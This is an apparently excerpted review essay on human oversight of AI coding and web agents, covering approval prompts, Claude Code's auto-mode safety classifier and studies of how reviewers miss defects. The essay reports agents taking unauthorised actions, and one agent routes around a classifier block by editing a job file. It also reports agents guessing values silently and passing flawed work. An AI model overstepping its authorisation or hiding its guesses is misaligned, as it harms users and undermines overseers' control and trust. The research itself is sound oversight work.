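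Many users chose to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. In June, about half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written their own rules for which commands could skip the prompt. A rule can cover a single test command, but most were broader. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere.

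*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command that gave little idea of its effect, such as `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever the script contains. Every report involves damage, so they can't show how often skipping the prompts leads to it.

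### What a 97% approval rate shows

By August, users approved 97% of the prompts they saw, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic suggests that many users were approving them by reflex. That may well be right, but the approval rate doesn't establish it, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

The approval rate doesn't show whether users catch dangerous commands. If 5 out of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands, a perfect reviewer approves 995 and someone who never reads the prompts approves all 1,000, a difference of half a percentage point. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000, and those 30 could include all five dangerous commands or none. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands.

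Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. Plans may be easier to judge because they contain more information than a single-line command. But rejecting a plan is also the usual way to improve it. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page, the user can approve the plan and let the agent work, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Someone who likes a plan but wants to add a step would choose the last option. The 39% therefore probably includes a lot of routine refinement, and comparing it with the 3% of commands that users refused is of little help in judging how many errors people catch in either.

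*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, gives more direct support to Anthropic's suspicion. 73% of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, but they were no more careful than the rest when approving actions. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers in safety-critical work did this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness. Some may skim the prompts because they plan to read the code later, but that would not help if a command had already deleted something outside the code.

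### One dangerous command per session

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into a coding study with testers hired through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, and Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with how auto mode, its automated alternative, handled the same commands.

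The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
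| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points and required a prompt for every command.

That is less than inattention alone would suggest. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 14% of the 116 commands it missed, or roughly 16, instead of the 6 they did catch. The numbers are small, but some of the missed commands probably looked harmless to the testers too. The classifier would have caught nearly everything the testers caught.

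The trial also measured habituation. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when each tester would see that command. If only fast workers got through 50 prompts, part of the drop could be due to differences between the testers rather than habituation.

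The early figure matters more than the decline because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts in that session. Showing fewer prompts might keep the detection rate from dropping to 5%, but people would still miss most dangerous commands. The testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their everyday work, or they may not have understood the commands.

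### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers could reasonably assume that no command would do harm in a test environment, and approve one they would have refused on their own laptop. They also had no project of their own to protect. These conditions probably made human review look worse than it is. But people are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, not subtly wrong like the deletion of the only signed lease. The lack of real consequences is unlikely to explain the whole result. People with something to lose would have to catch nearly four times as many commands as the testers did to catch even half of them.

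Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The classifier's instructions list kinds of command to block, and if the dangerous commands in the trial came from similar lists, the 89% figure overstates how well it works. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. In a separate test in March, though, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

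This objection applies less to the human result, which doesn't depend on how well the classifier works. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

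In the trial, 910 commands got past the testers and 116 got past the classifier. If those rates held in practice, switching to auto mode would let more dangerous commands through only if the agent proposed nearly eight times as many of them. Agents that run longer without interruption will propose more commands, but probably not eight times as many.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, and later for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's documentation sets out the order in which the harness deals with an action, with a few exceptions:

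1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules that would let arbitrary code run, such as the ones for Python.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. Anthropic's reason for not reviewing these edits is that users can inspect them through version control.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of other agents.

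The classifier is itself a language model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's function calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision. It normally doesn't see the results of those calls either. This protects it from misleading text in files and web pages, but limits what it can check. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier can't check whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

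Review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

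In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force push, which can overwrite work in a shared project. Under the current documentation, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous to clear a block, such as the branch that the force push would overwrite. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough, and a specific approval normally covers one action.

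When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually looks for a safer approach. For example, if the classifier blocks a command to delete a folder because it can't resolve the variable that stores the folder's name, the agent can try again with the exact path written out. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list, but the agent doesn't wait for them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

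If Anthropic had instead shown users a prompt for every action the classifier flagged, and they had responded as the trial's testers did, they would have approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands the classifier caught. People might pay more attention to a rare prompt that comes with a warning, but the trial didn't test this.

Users can still add their own checkpoints. A rule that requires a prompt before `git push`, which uploads code to a shared project, works in auto mode too. The classifier also enforces a boundary stated in the chat, such as "wait until I review before deploying", even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose the boundary if compaction removes the message, as Yue believes happened to her instruction. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that blocks the action.

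### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The agent caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

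This comparison avoids the trial's main weakness because these people had real projects to lose, but it is limited to flagged sessions. If six sessions of each kind contained serious harm, and the safety system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite the equal number of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged, or why. The system might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for instance, those sessions were longer and included more commands.

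Auto mode was still optional, so users had also chosen their own mode. Users may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. Harmful commands in manual mode may also have run without anyone approving them, because about half of terminal users had written rules that let some commands skip the prompt. Auto mode disables the broadest of these rules, so part of the gap may come from commands that nobody reviewed. That would still count in favour of auto mode as a product, but it would not show that a classifier judges better than a person who reads the prompt.

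### When the request is ambiguous

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer answering a prompt has to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. The trial mainly tested the first judgment, because its commands were dangerous whatever the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues, working independently of Anthropic, tested how well auto mode judges whether a command fits the task.

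The AmPermBench benchmark has 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster of computers, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many targets they could cover and whether they concern a test system or a more sensitive one. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the cluster also holds a job with almost the same name that the agent must leave alone. In a single run of each request in spring 2026, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of which went beyond what the user had authorised.

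| Actions | Unauthorised actions that auto mode allowed | Authorised actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits, which it did not review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The file edits show how an agent can get around a checkpoint without trying to. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel somebody else's job, but auto mode let the agent delete the same job from `jobs.json`. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent used another available tool. Deleting the entry counted as cancelling the job in the simulated environment. In many real projects, editing a local file would not affect a cluster, so the 81% may overstate the problem. The figure would be more realistic for teams that control their servers through project files.

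The 70.3% figure doesn't depend on this feature of the simulation. It probably reflects the information available to the classifier. A command that cancels one job by name looks deliberate, and without the list of jobs and their owners, nothing shows that the job is the wrong one. Auto mode missed 94% of the unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, compared with 78% when the request covered a wide range of targets, though differences between the tasks explain part of this gap.

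Overall, auto mode made little difference on these requests. The agent safely completed 32.8% of them in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The clearest improvement was in restarting services, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with the 17% that Anthropic measured on real cases, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their results also depend on an AI model's judgments of the actions, although a person who checked 50 of these agreed with 44. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, which now runs on a newer model by default and checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. The exact rates are probably out of date, but the classifier still isn't normally given what function calls return.

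AmPermBench didn't test people on the same requests. They might have done better than the classifier, since users often know which jobs are theirs. If human approval has an advantage over a classifier, it should appear on commands that are wrong only because they don't match what the user meant. But users would still have to read the job's name, and the trial gives little reason to expect they would after 50 prompts.

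### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users seem to approve individual actions less often and interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code sessions from before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

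Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That makes sense, because someone who sees a prompt before each action can object there and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more help. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. The figures are evidence that these users were still paying attention, but they don't show how many mistakes went unnoticed.

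The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 11% of cases it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight, but auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. Switching to auto mode may therefore remove some of these checkpoints along with the approval prompts.

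Anthropic argues from the usage data against requiring human approval for every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The later trial strengthens that argument considerably, but it doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better, since nobody has planted dangerous commands in the sessions of people who supervise that way.

### Restoring attention or replacing it

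Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that approval prompts wear people out, but want developers to rebuild human oversight. They argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, which arrive too fast to review properly, so they fall back on quick, habitual judgements. Over time they also do less of the underlying work themselves, and lose the skill and familiarity they need to recognise a rare failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over as machines become more capable.

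Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent using approvals as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then review the agent's work less carefully, which makes their approvals even less informative.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's trial supports the claim about habitual judgement, but a decline over a single session looks like habituation or fatigue, which a break might fix, rather than a loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the loss of skill comes mostly from research into other uses of AI and automation, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. They present the feedback loop as a risk, without evidence that it has already happened.

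Their remedies try to make reviewers think at important moments. Before a consequential action, the software might ask "what assumption does this approval rest on?", or have the user record their own view before seeing the agent's. It could also group related actions for the user to review together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. They could also plant known errors and treat a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a rest. Anthropic's trial was in effect a large test of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers can turn into workplace surveillance.

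They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan already under way. They agree that better explanations would help, but note that people often don't read explanations closely and that the explanations can be wrong. They reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because that would depend on advances nobody has demonstrated.

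None of these replies fully addresses auto mode, which needs only a second model that catches more than the user would, not an attentive user or a perfectly aligned agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only for properties that require no judgement, but auto mode's classifier also decides whether the user's words cover an action. For plainly destructive commands, the evidence favours the classifier over the way people use prompts now. AmPermBench suggests that the classifier was weak at deciding what the user meant, but there is no comparable figure for people.

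Auto mode could also make the irony of automation worse. After three blocks in a row, the user gets a prompt in the middle of a run they may not have been following, when something unusual is happening. They have to work out what the agent is trying to do before they can answer. It should help that these prompts are rare, but this also means the user gets little practice at judging them.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its March account warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful review of such changes. This advice assumes that people read an occasional, important prompt much more carefully than the testers read theirs. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. If Claude Code were similar, prompting only for irreversible actions would produce about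 one prompt in every 125 actions. A team that relies on such prompts could test whether its members read them by occasionally showing a dangerous command that can't run.

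## Checking the work once it is finished

Developers who let an agent run commands without reading them often plan to check the result instead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervise coding agents. Few of them watched an agent at work, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." They talked more about reviewing an agent's output than about any other kind of supervision.

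A final check can take a lot of effort, so several of the developers shortened it by treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or by reading the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Experiments with programmers and with users of a web agent show how both shortcuts can fail.

### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, such as billing members or managing the waitlist for a class. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a supplied set of checks. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied with the solution. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

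The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code had silent defects, meaning it was wrong but still passed the checks.

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. With some invented amounts, two tests that look equally sensible give very different results:

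| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| An $80 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $80 | $80 |
| An $80 charge and an $80 refund | $0 | $80 |

A participant who runs only the first test gets the correct answer even though the code is wrong. The second test exposes the defect if the participant works out what the total should be. Participants could also find the mistake by reading the code.

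Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The rate was highest for the billing defect (75%) and lowest for a defect in a function that merged overlapping class times (8%). That function also merged classes when one started exactly as the other ended. The overall rate is an average over six defects, and a different set could easily have produced a much higher or lower one.

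Participants rarely realised that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect (4.12) as when they resolved it (4.30), so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed almost nothing about the code.

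The six beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents was not associated with resolving more defects, so people who often delegate work to agents may be no better at checking it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have led the others to resolve it. Participants also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they resolved the defect (62% against 43%), which fits with reading and thinking. A harness that measured attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily misclassify these people as idle.

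### Checks that could not reveal the defect

Almost everybody did some checking beyond the supplied checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 cases:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a requirement of the task, but not the broken one | 5 |
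| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

The largest group of misses came from people who made an effort but didn't test anything specific. One participant said that when the test cases and the supplied checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried an input that did, and found the defect. Telling the first participant to check more carefully might only have led them to run the same example again.

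After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They resolved 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. The share who went beyond the supplied checks stayed at about 91%, but more of them recognised the defects their tests exposed. Practice and suspicion probably both contributed to the improvement. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Users rarely get such feedback on their own work, because nobody has a list of the defects they missed.

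Several participants left some of the checking to the agent, such as handling edge cases or writing tests. *FeatureArc* (2026), which had coding agents extend software in stages, suggests that this is unreliable. In the stages that followed a failure, agents failed to notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They repaired it in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice it, so detection was the bigger problem. The agents' own tests were also a poor guide to whether the code worked. In comparable runs, the code passed the hidden tests 53% of the time when the agent's final tests had passed and 48% when they had failed.

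Silent defects also occur without researchers planting them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 confirmed cases in 1,030 runs, about one in six, in which agents tried to repair code using two collections of security problems, although security flaws are probably easier to miss than most other errors.

### Attention after a visible failure

In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, people said that an obvious mistake made them check more carefully. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, a single correct task may have been enough for participants to relax again. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between.

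These groups are very small. The 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 cases from six. Two more successes would have raised the lower figure from 9% to 27%. A test that accounted for repeated results from the same people gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

The low figure of 9% is also hard to explain by fading attention alone. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so if the warning had simply worn off, they should have returned to roughly that rate. Chance probably accounts for some of the drop. Differences between the tasks could also have contributed, although the gap remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. Overall, participants resolved silent defects about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one, so the experiment gives little reason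 to expect a lasting benefit from an occasional obvious mistake.

### A family's aquarium tickets

Programmers can at least use tests to challenge an agent's result. People who ask an agent to find something on the web usually have only its answer and the trace, a record of its steps and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people use traces from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype with plan review and approval prompts. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

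In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. When the task was to put a pizza in an online cart, only one of nine completed attempts was wrong.

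In the ticket task, the agent's most common mistake was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents could get different prices. Only two participants discovered this assumption. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

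Some participants had doubts but did nothing about them. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants were also running two other tasks, which may have made them less thorough, but people are likely to do the same with agents at work. Several said they wanted to leave the agent running and return later because it was slow.

The question left some decisions open. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average or only weekend prices. An agent can't find the right choice on the website, because it depends on when the family plans to go.

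### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether finished answers were correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to screenshots, and also made the full trace available.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
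| Cited evidence | A short explanation linked to the pages used | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | Conditions the answer had to meet, and choices the agent had made | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

These percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each summary came with its own set of questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder. The ranking is a reason to test lists of requirements and assumptions further, but it doesn't establish that they work better. These lists also took the longest to review, and participants using them went back to the full trace more often.

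Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One said that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. A sensible process makes a correct answer more likely, but it doesn't show that the agent carried out each step properly. In a flowchart of the ticket task, a box labelled "find youth price" would look the same whether the agent had found the price or guessed it. The developers who used the agent's plan to judge its work also risked overlooking steps it had carried out badly.

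A guessed price appears in the calculation, but an assumption about where the family lives may not, so a reader has to think of it unprompted. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that people often miss such gaps. In the study, 800 people read a model's reasoning about a moral question, with one kind of error planted in some versions. Participants flagged an error in 69% of the versions with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing premise or step. They also flagged 15.5% of the versions with no planted error, so some of the 39% were probably guesses.

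The pattern makes sense for agents too, although moral questions are very different from ticket prices and each person saw only one example. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences on the page, but must compare the page with what they already know to find an omission.

People do not always prefer the presentation that best helps them check a model's work. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six ways of presenting a model's reasoning on 50 participants. Participants preferred plans and problems broken into parts, but were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms when the reasoning was correct. A company that chose its review screen based on what users prefer could therefore make their reviews less accurate.

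### Lists of requirements and assumptions

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a requirement was a condition someone could write down before the run, such as four visits or two adults. An assumption was a choice that affected the answer but was hard to predict. The ticket task shows why requirements and assumptions need separate lists.

Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the older child's ticket costs $30, the younger child gets in free and the annual passes cost $200 in total. These prices are invented. The agent reports a saving of 4 × $110 − $200 = $240. The arithmetic is right, and the answer covers the correct family and number of visits, so it meets every requirement. It also depends on at least three assumptions:

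| Assumption | What might be true instead | Saving in that case |
|---|---|---|
| The older child's ticket costs $30, which is the agent's guess | It costs $25 | $220 |
| The family lives outside Washington State | Residents pay $32 per adult | $176 |
| The family visits on days with the price the agent saw | Adults pay $45 on the days they go | $280 |

The parents couldn't guess any of this from the figure of $240. With the list, they can correct the second assumption immediately, because they know where they live. They can also say when they plan to visit. For the child's ticket, they can see from the list which price to look up, which is much quicker than repeating the whole search.

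The agent's assumptions about residency also seem to have depended on how each website worked. For the aquarium, where visitors had to tick a box to claim residency, the agent consistently assumed that the family were not residents. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which showed all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family were residents. A user who had checked the museum answer and found it correct would have had no reason to expect the opposite assumption at the aquarium.

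Listing assumptions does not guarantee that people find more errors. In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed both lists alongside the full trace. Each requirement had a symbol showing whether the answer met it, contradicted it or left it unknown, and participants could click through to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with one close to the original. Half the answers were wrong.

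| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught one (out of 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the first row are calculated from the paper's other figures. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants rejected two correct answers with the original interface and none with the new one. The study was small, and the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The evidence that participants became more confident when they missed an error is a little stronger, though its interval comes close to zero.

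The green tick marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The lists were also made by hand. A finished product would need software to identify the agent's assumptions, and any it missed would stay hidden behind a list that looked complete. Two participants became suspicious when an answer came with few or no listed assumptions, but most people probably wouldn't.

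Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found much the same with a different tool. HANSEL picks out the pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms, so that the user can continue from there. Only about a quarter of the steps in the runs they examined were needed to verify the answer, so this removes a lot of clutter. The 14 participants took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases (68%) with the tool and 17 of 28 (61%) without it. Their average confidence over all tasks rose much more, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

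Faster checking is still useful, especially for people who would otherwise not check. But a user who feels more certain may be more willing to act on the answer without checking it again. In both studies, the tools made it easier to inspect what the agent had done but did less to help people judge whether it was right.

A requirement can also be wrong itself. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 86 programmers could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. An assertion is a line of code that, like a requirement, states what must be true of a function's result. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. For one function that returns the items two lists share, 10% recognised that the assertion was wrong.

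Plain-English explanations did not improve participants' accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when they had no explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. They were more confident with the incomplete explanation. Requirements for a family outing are much easier to read than assertions, so these rates won't carry over directly. Still, someone has to check the list against what the user wanted before the ticks can be relied on.

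### What an earlier pause would have exposed

Every study in this section tested people on finished work, except the first trace study, where people could also intervene during the run. None compared an early check with a late one on the same errors, but a reader can still work out from the errors when somebody could have seen them.

| Error | When it arose | What an earlier pause would probably have shown |
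|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed the youth price | When it could not find the price | The problem, if the agent stopped and reported it at that point |
| The agent assumed the wrong residency | When it chose which ticket prices to use | The problem, if the pause drew attention to that choice |
| The billing function ignored refunds | While the agent wrote the function | Nothing more than the final check, unless the plan spelled out how to treat refunds |
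| A function for class tags restored duplicates | In its last step | Correct work |

A pause would have helped most when the price turned out to be missing, because the user could have looked it up or told the agent to leave the answer incomplete. A plan review would have come too early, because the plan would only have included a step to find the price. A pause a few steps later might also have failed, since by then the guess would have looked like any other number in the calculation.

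A harness that asks for approval only before risky actions would have missed both ticket errors. Putting a guessed price into a calculation doesn't send, buy or delete anything, and leaving a box unticked involves no action at all.

The user could have prevented the residency error before the run by mentioning where the family lived. A question about museum tickets in the HANSEL study included this detail, describing the family as "living in Washington State". But it is much harder to think of residency before seeing that it matters. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many assumptions arise at decisions nobody can predict during planning, and that asking about all of them would burden the user too much.

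The agent could instead estimate how much each assumption matters. In the invented example, residency changes the saving by $64, and the guessed price changes it by $20. The agent could stop to ask about residency and list the guessed price with its answer. Estimating would work for calculations, where the agent can try different values, but only if it recognises that it has made an assumption. It would be less useful for choices such as whether to trust a website.

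Earlier pauses help less with the silent defects. The agent wrote each function in one go, so at a pause right after the billing function, the user would still have needed to test a refund or read the code, just as in the final check. A plan to "ignore refunds and cancellations" would have exposed the mistake, but a plan to "handle refunds and cancellations" would have looked fine.

A pause could even have misled a reviewer in the task with the class tags. The function was supposed to treat "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same tag. It merged them correctly at first, but then treated them as different when it sorted the list. Someone who checked the merged tags before the sorting step would have found nothing wrong, and might then have checked the final list less closely.

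Earlier checks save time on redoing work, and they can also limit the damage from an error even when they don't make it easier to see. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests, where each request built on the code left by the one before. When that code had passed hidden tests, the agents' results were within 4 percentage points of their results on code written by human developers. They failed far more often when they built on unverified code.

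This is a good reason to check between requests, but the benefit depends on what the check can detect. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues left 61% of the silent defects in place after checking, and the next request would have built on all of them. A user who pauses after the billing function would do better to try a case that the supplied checks leave out, such as a charge followed by a full refund, than to rerun those checks.

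## Undoing an agent's actions

When an agent's action is easy to undo, the user can review it afterwards instead of approving it first. An agent that moves 140 documents into the wrong subfolders has done little harm if the user can put them back with one command. Approving every move at five seconds each would take almost twelve minutes, while looking over the folder afterwards might take three, plus a minute to reverse a couple of bad moves. The user has to review an action beforehand if it is hard or impossible to undo, such as sending an email, which nobody can take back once the wrong person has read it.

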